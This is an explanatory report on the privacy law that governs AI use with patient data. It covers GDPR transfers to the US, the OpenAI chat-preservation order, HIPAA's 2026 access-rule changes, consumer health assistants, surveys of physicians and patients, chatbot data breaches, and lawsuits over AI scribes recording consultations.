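The GDPR lets a hospital send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the data stay protected there. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. The EU Court of Justice struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by Max Schrems. In 2020 it objected that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy.

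The current decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023. It relies on an American executive order that limits surveillance and on a Data Protection Review Court that hears Europeans' complaints. An American company joins by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it follows the framework's principles. The Lyon hospital can then send it data without further transfer safeguards, though the hospital still needs a legal basis, an Article 9 exception and a processor contract.

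Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the Review Court was not independent, because it belongs to the executive branch, and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge. The General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025 (case T-553/23). It found that the attorney general could dismiss the Review Court's judges only for cause, and that the 2020 ruling required only that a court be able to review bulk collection afterwards.

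The General Court examined American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's dismissal of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The Board checks how the agencies apply the safeguards. The court noted that the Commission must monitor such changes and suspend its decision if protection falls too far. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

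Many hospitals also sign standard contractual clauses, model terms that the Commission issued in 2021, in case the framework becomes invalid. Because the clauses cannot bind the American government, the hospital must assess whether American law would prevent the company from complying with them and, if so, add protection such as encryption. In recommendations from 2020 and 2021, the EDPB could find no effective technical measure for a cloud company that needs readable text, as an ordinary language model does, if the company's government has excessive powers of access. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework because of American surveillance, the same objection would apply to the clauses.

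Hosting data in Europe avoids a routine transfer, but American law can still apply. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control under a valid order, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that the American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

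People disagree about how much a hospital should worry about foreign orders for its data. The EDPB does not treat the mere possibility of such an order as a transfer, but a European subsidiary that obeyed one would be making a transfer. Article 48 of the GDPR allows companies to rely on a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement or if another ground for transfer applies. A hospital also has to consider the risk when it decides whether the provider offers "sufficient guarantees" under Article 28. In 2020 France's highest administrative court acknowledged such a risk for the Health Data Hub, a national research platform on Microsoft's cloud, but refused to suspend it. The risk to any one patient in Lyon is probably small, but the hospital cannot remove it by choosing a data centre in Paris.

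### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

The 2025 preservation order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. If a Plus user deleted a chat about an HIV test that June, OpenAI had to store it separately for the lawsuit instead of erasing it by the end of July.

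District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end it, and the duty to preserve new chats stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already preserved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

A second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept as part of its normal operations. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because identifying details would be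 removed and a protective order restricts who may see the chats. The protective order is probably the more important safeguard, since a long conversation about someone's health, job and family can identify them without a name.

Deletion promises usually contain an exception for legal duties, and OpenAI's 30-day limit still has one. But Article 17 of the GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure on the basis of a legal obligation only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could instead have relied on the exception for data needed for legal claims, but it would have had to show that it needed every deleted chat for those claims.

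The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because there was nothing to preserve. It also did not affect clinics that followed OpenAI's BAA, because the 2024 version allowed PHI only in ChatGPT Enterprise and the zero-retention API. OpenAI has since extended its BAA to services that store data for weeks or until the customer deletes it. A similar order today could cover patients' records in those services, and HIPAA would permit OpenAI's customers to disclose what a court expressly ordered.

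### Four ways to deploy a model

| Deployment | What it makes easier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with a BAA or processor contract | Security of the servers; breach reports; a ban on training | Minimum necessary; excluded features; retention; transfers from the EU |
| Private cloud, with the model in the hospital's own cloud account | Control of logs, encryption keys and region | The cloud company is still a business associate or processor; American law, if it is American |
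| Downloaded model on site | No disclosure to a provider; no transfer; deletion of logs | All security work; access limits; possible personal data in the model |
| Removal of identifiers before sending | Less data in every later copy | Missed identifiers; recognisable histories; tasks that need the identity |

A hosted service with a BAA suits the Ohio clinic, which has no staff to run servers. The clinic's remaining duties mostly concern what it sends and which features it leaves on. Dhiman advises that a BAA explicitly cover hosting, training, logging and evaluation, since an agreement that mentions only storage doesn't address the main risks of a language model.

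"Private cloud" can mean different arrangements. If a hospital rents computers and runs a downloaded model on them, no model company receives the prompts. If it calls a commercial model through its cloud account, the arrangement is closer to a hosted service, and the model's developer may still require logging, as Anthropic does for its strongest models on every platform.

A hospital that runs a model on site can be most certain about data retention and transfers. But it must also do the work that a provider would otherwise do, such as installing security updates, limiting access and keeping audit logs. Under the EDPB's test, the hospital may have to justify storing the model if personal data remain in it. It can also use only models whose developers publish the parameters, which excludes the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

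In the fourth approach, which can be combined with any of the others, software in the hospital replaces names, dates and numbers with codes, keeps the key, sends the coded letter, and puts the real details back into the answer. OpenAI has published a downloadable model for finding such identifiers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). A hospital that runs it locally can remove the identifiers without sending the original letter to anyone.

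Software that removes identifiers misses some of them, so the Ohio clinic should sign a BAA anyway, and the Lyon hospital should keep its processor contract. Removing identifiers is still worthwhile, because those the software catches never enter the provider's cache or the safety log and are never held under a court's preservation order.

Dhiman would choose among designs by asking whether the task needs identities, whether raw data leave the institution, and whether staff will question the system about identifiable records. A summary of a discharge letter needs the medicines and the diagnosis but not the patient's name, so coding works well. A search for all of Mrs Martin's earlier admissions does need her identity, but the hospital can run it in its own record system and send the model only the passages it finds.

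## Consumer health assistants that HIPAA does not cover

A clinic's agreement with its model provider does not protect a patient who uses a chatbot at home. If the Ohio patient sends her discharge letter to a consumer assistant, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not the assistant's. The company behind the assistant received the letter from her and is acting for her, not for the clinic, so it is not the clinic's business associate.

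Similar product names make it easy to miss whether HIPAA applies. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and signs a business associate agreement (BAA) for it. ChatGPT Health is a consumer product without a BAA. HIPAA can therefore cover a letter that OpenAI holds through the hospital product but not the same letter held through the consumer one. If a clinic offers its patients an assistant through its portal, the company running it for the clinic is a business associate, and HIPAA applies.

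### What the assistants connect to and promise

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and opened it to all users in the United States in July. It is a separate area of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. Another company, b.well, retrieves the records from American health care providers at the patient's request.

At the launch, OpenAI said it would store Health chats, files and memories separately from a user's other chats, and that nothing from Health would flow back into those chats. Information can move the other way, so an ordinary chat about a recent house move may inform a Health answer. OpenAI also said it would not train its foundation models on Health conversations. Foundation models are its large general-purpose models, so the promise does not clearly rule out training a smaller one, such as a safety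 filter.

Users can disconnect a source and delete Health memories at any time. The Ohio patient would also have to delete her chats, since any answer about her kidney results stays in them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but the preservation order in the New York Times case overrode that schedule for consumer accounts in 2025.

Rivals soon announced similar features. In January, Anthropic said that paying Claude subscribers in the United States could connect health records and lab results, and that it would not train on those data. In March, Microsoft announced Copilot Health for American adults, with a separate space for health and a similar promise about training. These promises go further than the companies' ordinary consumer terms, but each company sets its own terms and can change them for data it collects later.

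### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

HHS proposed its changes to the Privacy Rule in January 2021. The final version takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) puts the compliance deadline 180 days later, with extra time to amend some business associate agreements. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives the deadline as 19 July 2027.

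From then on, a clinic must answer a patient's request for her own records as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, instead of the current 30. The clinic can take one extension of up to 30 days if, within the first 15, it explains the delay in writing and says when it will finish. If the Ohio patient asks on 2 August 2027, the clinic has until 17 August, or 16 September with the extension. Asking her to clarify the request does not pause the deadline, according to *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule* on the compliance blog HIPAA Path. If state law sets a shorter deadline, that deadline applies.

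The rule also treats sending records to an app the patient chooses as part of the patient's right of access. Pennic describes a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. By that definition, records sent under the new right go to software outside HIPAA. The clinic has to send the records in the form the app needs only if it can produce them that way. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that one technology company may offer both consumer apps and hospital products, and that the clinic has to handle requests from the two differently.

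A clinic may not make its portal the only way to request records, and it may not charge for records that a patient views or downloads through a portal, a personal health app or a certified API. Gayed reports that HHS estimates all the fee changes together will save patients about $1.47 million a year. That is very little nationwide, so fees were probably not what kept most people from getting their records. The shorter deadline and the explicit recognition of apps should matter more.

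HHS dropped some proposals that would have gone further, including one that would have required a clinic to forward a patient's request to another provider. Someone who sees specialists at five hospitals therefore still has to ask each of them.

### How much of the record goes, and to whom

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not limit these transfers, because it exempts disclosures to the patient. If the Ohio patient asks for everything, the app can receive her diagnoses, her medicines, the note about her drinking and her daughter's phone number. It would also receive remarks about her mental health in the ordinary chart, but not psychotherapy notes kept separately.

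The final rule creates a second way for PHI to leave HIPAA's protection. Under the new § 164.506(c)(6), a clinic or insurer may send PHI to social services agencies, community organisations and home care providers without the patient's authorisation, in order to coordinate that patient's care. In Gayed's example, an insurer's care manager talks to a housing agency about a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments. Many of these recipients are not covered entities, so if a caseworker at the agency then pasted the details into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA would usually not apply.

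HHS also proposed in 2021 lifting the minimum necessary standard for care coordination between providers and health plans. A clinic would need to check whether the final text includes this exception before relying on it. The proposed exception would not have covered a clinic's disclosure of whole charts to a model company, because the company is neither a provider nor a health plan.

### Warnings and identity checks

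HHS said in 2019 that a clinic generally may not refuse to send records to an app because it distrusts what the app will do with them, and that the clinic is not responsible under HIPAA for what happens to them afterwards. The clinic can still tell the patient that HIPAA will not protect the app's copy. HIPAA Path advises clinics to plan what they will tell patients about the limits of their responsibility, and to update staff scripts and privacy notices to match.

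Few patients read those notices, and clinics will no longer have to ask for a signature acknowledging them. NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, summarised the proposal as replacing the signature with a right to discuss the notice with someone the clinic designates. That could help a patient who already has a question, but a sentence on the screen where she approves the transfer would reach far more people. It should be specific, such as "This company does not have to follow HIPAA", which is more useful to her than a general warning about privacy.

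The clinic also has to make sure that the request is genuine. For example, a former husband who knows the patient's birth date and old address could open an account in her name and ask the clinic to send her chart to an app he controls. A coalition of health care organisations that included the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives warned HHS that a clinic must separately establish who is asking, which record belongs to that person, and whether the patient authorised this recipient.

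Gayed says the rule forbids checks that impede access if a less burdensome one is practicable, while HIPAA Path says clinics need not always choose the least burdensome method. Both can be right if a somewhat stricter check does not impede access. A security code sent to the phone number in the chart would probably be allowed, whereas a notarised form would not. HIPAA Path adds that the rule does not specifically confirm that a clinic may contact a patient to ask whether she requested a transfer to a particular app, the check that would stop the former husband.

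### What American law requires of the apps

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule against companies that HIPAA does not cover. The rule applies to vendors of personal health records, companies that work with them, and their service providers. After a breach of unsecured, identifiable health information, a vendor must notify the people affected within 60 days, the same deadline as under HIPAA. It must also notify the FTC and, in some cases, the media.

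The rule's scope depends on how it defines "personal health record" and "breach of security". A personal health record is an electronic record that can draw information from several sources. In *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC counted an app that combines what a user types with data from a fitness tracker as a personal health record. It also treated an app's disclosure of health information without the user's authorisation as a "breach of security", so a breach can occur without hacking.

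The FTC has since withdrawn that statement. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, issued in the second half of 2026, says that the statement offered minimal benefit and that rulemaking had superseded it. The withdrawal changes less than it may seem to, because the FTC amended the rule itself in 2024 to count unauthorised disclosures as breaches too, and a rule binds companies while a policy statement does not.

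ChatGPT Health seems to fit the definition of a personal health record because it can combine hospital records, wearable data and what the user types. An ordinary chatbot is a harder case. If the patient pastes her letter into a chat and connects no other data, the company can argue that it offers a general writing tool and does not keep health records, even though a leak of the letter would harm her just as much.

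The FTC did not enforce its Health Breach Notification Rule for more than a decade. Its first case, in February 2023, was against GoodRx, a prescription discount site. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and other advertising companies without telling them. GoodRx paid $1.5 million and had to stop sharing health data for advertising. A few months later, the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid a $100,000 penalty under the rule.

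The FTC can also act against deceptive practices in general, which is the power that matters most for a promise about training. If a company said it would not train on health chats and did so anyway, the FTC could treat the promise as deception. In July 2026, the FTC and several states took action against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over privacy practices that they called deceptive and unlawful. But this power is much weaker against a company whose terms openly allow what it does.

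Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. People can have their data deleted and sue companies that break the law. The law protects Washington residents and people whose data a company collects there, so it usually would not protect the Ohio patient.

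| | HIPAA, at the clinic | FTC's breach rule, for health apps | Washington's law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Only for listed purposes or with authorisation | Unauthorised sharing counts as a breach | Separate consent | Legal basis and an Article 9 exception |
| Deletion | No right | No right | Right to deletion | Right to erasure, with exceptions |
| Who can act | HHS | FTC | State attorney general; individuals | Data protection authorities; individuals |

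Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in November 2025, would extend privacy rules to health apps and wearable devices outside HIPAA. A narrower 2026 bill would ban the sale of health data that people enter into AI systems. It would stop a chatbot company from selling a diagnosis to a data broker, but the ban alone would not stop the company from using the diagnosis itself, for example to train a model or choose which advertisements to show.

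### The GDPR follows the letter

In France the patient's letter keeps its legal protection when she shares it. A company that offers her an assistant becomes the controller for the copy she uploads, and it will usually need her explicit consent because the letter contains health data. She can later withdraw that consent and ask the company to erase the copy.

OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Ordinary ChatGPT is available there, so the patient in Lyon can still paste the letter into it. She then has stronger legal rights than the patient in Ohio but uses a less protective product. Her letter is stored with her other chats, and OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out.

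A European user's rights also depend on enforcement. noyb's two complaints about false statements in ChatGPT, from 2024 and 2025, are still pending in Ireland, and a court in Rome overturned the Garante's fine against OpenAI. If the company behind an American's app breaks a promise, the FTC may act sooner, but the user cannot make it take up her case.

### Whose decision it is

The argument for open access starts with patients' right to use their own information. Kristen Valdes, who runs b.well, told a conference in November that she manages more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease and sees specialists in several states. She blamed one incident in her daughter's care on systems that had not shared a warning about an unsuitable treatment. Health Data Management, which reported the talk, points out that she gave no clinical record that others could check, and her company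 makes money by moving records. Still, the difficulty she describes is real. A patient with heart failure and nine medicines has good reason to want one service that holds the whole list and can answer questions late at night.

Supporters can also point out that a separate space is better than what people do already. Someone who cannot connect her records will download a PDF and paste it into an ordinary chat, where the company may train on it by default. Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights, said she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

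The argument against these transfers is that patients do not foresee all the consequences when they approve them. A woman who shares her records to get help with her blood pressure tablets may not consider that they also include a note on her drinking and the phone number of her daughter, who did not agree to the transfer. Some consequences come years later. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its customers' data were among the assets that a buyer could acquire. A lawyer in a custody dispute may ask a court for a parent's chatbot history, and the chatbot company would not have to apply HIPAA's conditions on disclosures in legal proceedings.

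GAO reports that, in HHS's view, the rule promotes the sharing of records while continuing to protect their privacy and security. That is a fair description of the clinic's copy, but protection of the app's copy depends on the company's promises, the FTC and the laws of the state where the patient lives.

Letting people choose what to send from clinics and apps would help more than blocking transfers, which would leave patients with the PDF and the ordinary chat. An assistant that checks for drug interactions needs the medicines list and the latest kidney results, so a patient could send those two items and leave out the discharge letter. Patients can already ask their clinic for part of their record, but a single "connect" button makes them unlikely to do so.

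## Surveys, reported breaches and lawsuits over AI use in health care

Patients decide whether to connect their records to an app, but they rarely decide whether their doctor uses AI, and many do not know if the doctor does. Surveys of doctors and patients give a rough idea of how common doctors' use of AI has become. Breach reports and lawsuits cover the far fewer cases in which somebody noticed and objected.

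### What doctors report

In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) supports a somewhat lower figure. The AMA surveyed 1,692 American physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and asked which of 17 listed uses of AI they currently "incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one use, 19% chose none, and 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The AMA reached 81% by adding the unsure physicians to those who chose at least one use.

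The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so 72% is the fairer comparison with the 38%. The AMA has also lengthened its list of uses and started counting partly completed questionnaires. These changes probably explain only a small part of the rise, since the share choosing at least one use was still 48% in 2024.

What the doctors use AI for matters more for privacy. The most common use, summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), need not involve patient data. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) normally does, as do summarising charts (28%) and documenting visits or billing codes (28%). The share of respondents who used AI with patient information was therefore between about 30% and 72%.

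Self-reporting can bias these figures in either direction. Doctors who are interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Others may not realise that a feature of their record system uses AI, or may not want to admit to using a tool their hospital forbids. The AMA did not check the answers against what hospitals had installed. It also found that 42% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about privacy when using AI tools from their own institution, and 71% when using other tools.

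### What patients know

The polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care. Another 37% said no, and 46% were not sure.

One survey counts patients and the other counts doctors, so the gap between 16% and 81% does not measure secret use. Ashoo, an American physician, points out in the newsletter *Disclosure Without Control* (2026) that the AMA's figure includes doctors who use AI only to look up treatment guidelines, which a patient might not consider AI use in their own care.

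Even so, 16% is probably too low, because AI has been used in a patient's care if even one of their doctors used it. If the 28% of physicians who document visits or billing codes with AI did so for every patient, someone who saw three physicians chosen at random would have a 63% chance of having seen at least one of them (1 − 0.72³). The real chance is lower, since doctors do not use these tools at every visit, but it would have to be far lower to match what patients told Pew. Among patients who knew of AI use in their care, only 22% said they understood it very or extremely well.

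In Pew's survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI use. The same share wanted to know if AI took notes during an appointment, and 56% wanted to know even if it only scheduled one. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, they ranked patient consent and disclosure requirements last. That does not mean they object to telling patients, since a new duty would give them little reason to adopt a tool. As for patients' own use of AI, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about it.

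The hospital in Lyon has to tell patients which companies, or kinds of company, receive their data, but HIPAA does not require this of the Ohio clinic. Some American states have added their own duties. Ashoo quotes a Texas law that requires providers to disclose AI used "in relation to health care service or treatment", which would seem to cover the Ohio clinic's summary tool if the clinic were in Texas. California's law applies to certain AI-generated messages to patients, so it would not cover a summary for the chart. It also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

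Ashoo also describes a proposal by Mello and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA to base the ethical duty to notify patients on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a meaningful chance to act on the information. The first criterion suits a tool that reads cancer scans but largely leaves out privacy, because recording a conversation does not physically endanger anyone. The second strongly supports telling patients about recording, since a patient who knows about it can ask the doctor to stop.

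### What people write about online

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit discussions instead of survey responses. The researchers collected about 5.8 million posts and comments from 14 medical communities, from January 2020 to March 2026. A keyword search found 11,981 discussions that seemed to be about AI in health care. A small model trained on 1,400 hand-labelled examples then identified 6,514 that discussed security, privacy or trust, and GPT-4o sorted these by topic.

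The most common topics were human oversight of AI (31.6%) and clinical safety (about 29%). Only 1.7% of posts were labelled as concerning personally identifiable information and about 0.5% as concerning data sharing with third parties. The researchers conclude that worries about oversight, safety and accountability outweigh traditional privacy concerns.

That conclusion depends partly on how they divided the subject. Their broader themes of data usage, collection and retention together account for 35% of the posts, compared with 46% for the theme that contains oversight and safety. Many posts in the privacy themes did not fall under any of the narrower labels. Reddit users are not typical patients, and these communities include clinicians and medical students. People are also unlikely to complain that a hospital sends recordings to an outside company if they do not know that it does.

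### Personal accounts and reported breaches

The security company Netskope monitors its customers' network traffic, so its figures do not depend on what staff admit. *GenAI drives patient data policy breaches in healthcare* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 89% of generative AI policy violations at a group of Netskope's health care customers over 13 months involved regulated data, such as patient records, compared with 31% across all industries. These percentages do not measure how often staff break the rules, since a hospital with ten violations and one with 10,000 could both have a share of 89%. Health care organisations also hold more regulated data than most, which may explain part of the difference.

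The technology news site DIGIT reported that the share of health care workers using personal AI accounts fell from 87% to 71% in a year, presumably among those who use generative AI. Over the same period, the share of health care organisations with software that controls what staff may send to AI tools rose from 31% to 54%. Approved tools seem to be slowly drawing workers away from personal accounts.

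In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a warning, *Caution* (2024), after several organisations reported that employees had entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one case, described in Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), a family doctor's assistant entered patients' medical data into a program based on ChatGPT. A technology company stored the data on its servers and may have used them for training. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the assistant had violated agreements.

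Although the employee had disobeyed the practice, the practice was still the controller under the GDPR and had to keep the records confidential and report the breach to the regulator. Pinsent Masons warns that organisations risk fines if they fail to report such breaches, and advises employers to use examples like this one in staff training.

Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* reports that someone at the American health system inadvertently uploaded a file containing limited patient information to an outside AI platform on 25 May 2026. The upload happened during a research study that a review board had approved. The health system investigated, asked for the information to be deleted and notified patients. A review board's approval covers the disclosures in the study plan, so it does not make an accidental upload lawful.

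In another breach, on 7 November 2025, a Hawaii State Hospital employee put a colleague's personnel details into the free version of ChatGPT to reformat them, according to the hospital's *Report of Security Breach*. HIPAA excludes employment records, so this was not a HIPAA breach, but the hospital still reported it to the state. It also told staff that they would need to complete training before using generative AI.

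Such a detailed public report about one person's data is unusual. HHS publishes a list of HIPAA breaches that affect 500 or more people, so a nurse who pastes one discharge letter into a chatbot causes a breach too small to be listed. More often, nobody finds out. A doctor who types a patient's history into a personal account on a private phone leaves no trace in the hospital's systems, and Netskope cannot detect it either. The number of reported cases is therefore almost useless for estimating how often staff misuse chatbots. A hospital that starts monitoring its network may report more breaches even as its staff become more careful.

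Penalties are also an imperfect guide. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) often pursues organisations over their risk analysis, so the settlement in a case that began with a chatbot might barely mention the chatbot.

### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Most of the lawsuits concern AI scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The law firm Alston & Bird cites a study in which scribes cut documentation time by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and after-hours work on records by 29.3%. But the tools record everything said in the room, including remarks a doctor would never write down.

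HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so a patient can complain to OCR but needs another law to seek damages. A hospital that uses an AI scribe may also have complied with HIPAA if it has a BAA with the scribe's maker. HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in place, and California requires everyone in a confidential conversation, including any relative who comes with the patient, to agree before anyone records it.

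Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025 (*Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, Becker's Hospital Review). *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the allegations. Sharp began using an AI scribe made by Abridge in April 2025. Saucedo learned that it had recorded his July appointment only when he read his medical notes, which stated that he had agreed to the recording. He says nobody asked him. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised and told him that the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

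Saucedo relies on California's recording law and its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which his lawyers say requires written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with outside companies. The act allows some disclosures to companies that process data for providers, so Sharp has a possible defence to that claim. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and a court order against using the tool without proper consent.

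The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and ArcaMax reports that the complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation under the state penal code. At one violation per patient, damages for 100,000 patients would total $500 million, more than 200 times HIPAA's yearly cap for one provision. A court would award far less if most patients had agreed to the recording, but the possibility of such a large award gives health systems a strong reason to settle.

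In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California. They also brought a claim under the federal Wiretap Act, which is harder to win because the act normally lets one participant record a conversation unless the purpose is a crime or another wrong. Alston & Bird stresses that, according to these plaintiffs, the violation occurs at the moment of recording. If a court agrees, the health systems could not defend themselves by showing that the vendor promptly deleted the audio. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, so these cases may depend on whether doctors used one.

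*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit that makes a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. An Illinois case concerned an AI phone service that allegedly recorded and analysed dental patients' calls. A federal judge dismissed the wiretapping claims in January 2026 but allowed the patients to try again, according to the blog post *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026).

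A parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, accusing it of letting Abridge improve its products with recordings of children's appointments, according to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). The parent also says that nobody mentioned Abridge's AI scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio, unlike California, generally allows one participant to record a conversation without the others' consent, so the claim about product improvement may matter more there than the recording itself. If the recordings identified the children, HIPAA's limits on a business associate's own use of PHI would apply, but only HHS or a state attorney general could enforce them.

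| Defendant | Court | Main complaint | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | California state court | Recording without consent; false consent notes | Open in April 2026 |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Federal court, California | Recording without clear notice | Early stage, April 2026 |
| Heartland Dental and RingCentral | Federal court, Illinois | AI analysis of patients' calls | Wiretapping claims dismissed in January 2026; patients may amend them |
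| Allegheny Health Network | Pennsylvania | Recording that breaks state wiretapping law | Recently filed, November 2026 |
| Dayton Children's Hospital | Federal court | Recordings used to improve the vendor's products | Hospital disputes the claims, November 2026 |

Patients may also struggle to obtain recordings of their visits. In Washington state, Gail Renee Raphael asked a court for the audio of a telehealth visit at which her doctor said she would stop treating her. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an AMA article by Henry, reports that the judge refused on 7 August 2026. State law lets providers withhold information that they compile and use solely for administrative purposes, and the judge held that helping a doctor write a note is such a purpose. The AMA had supported the clinic, arguing that a recording is like dictation or handwritten notes and that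 only the doctor's final note reflects professional judgement.

The comparison with handwritten notes works if the clinic deletes the audio once the note is finished. It is less convincing if a vendor also uses the audio to improve its product, because the purpose is then no longer solely administrative. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling also leaves patients with little means of proving that a note is wrong, such as the record of consent that Saucedo disputed in his chart. In Lyon, a patient could request a copy of the recording under Article 15 of the GDPR if she asked before the hospital and its vendor deleted it.
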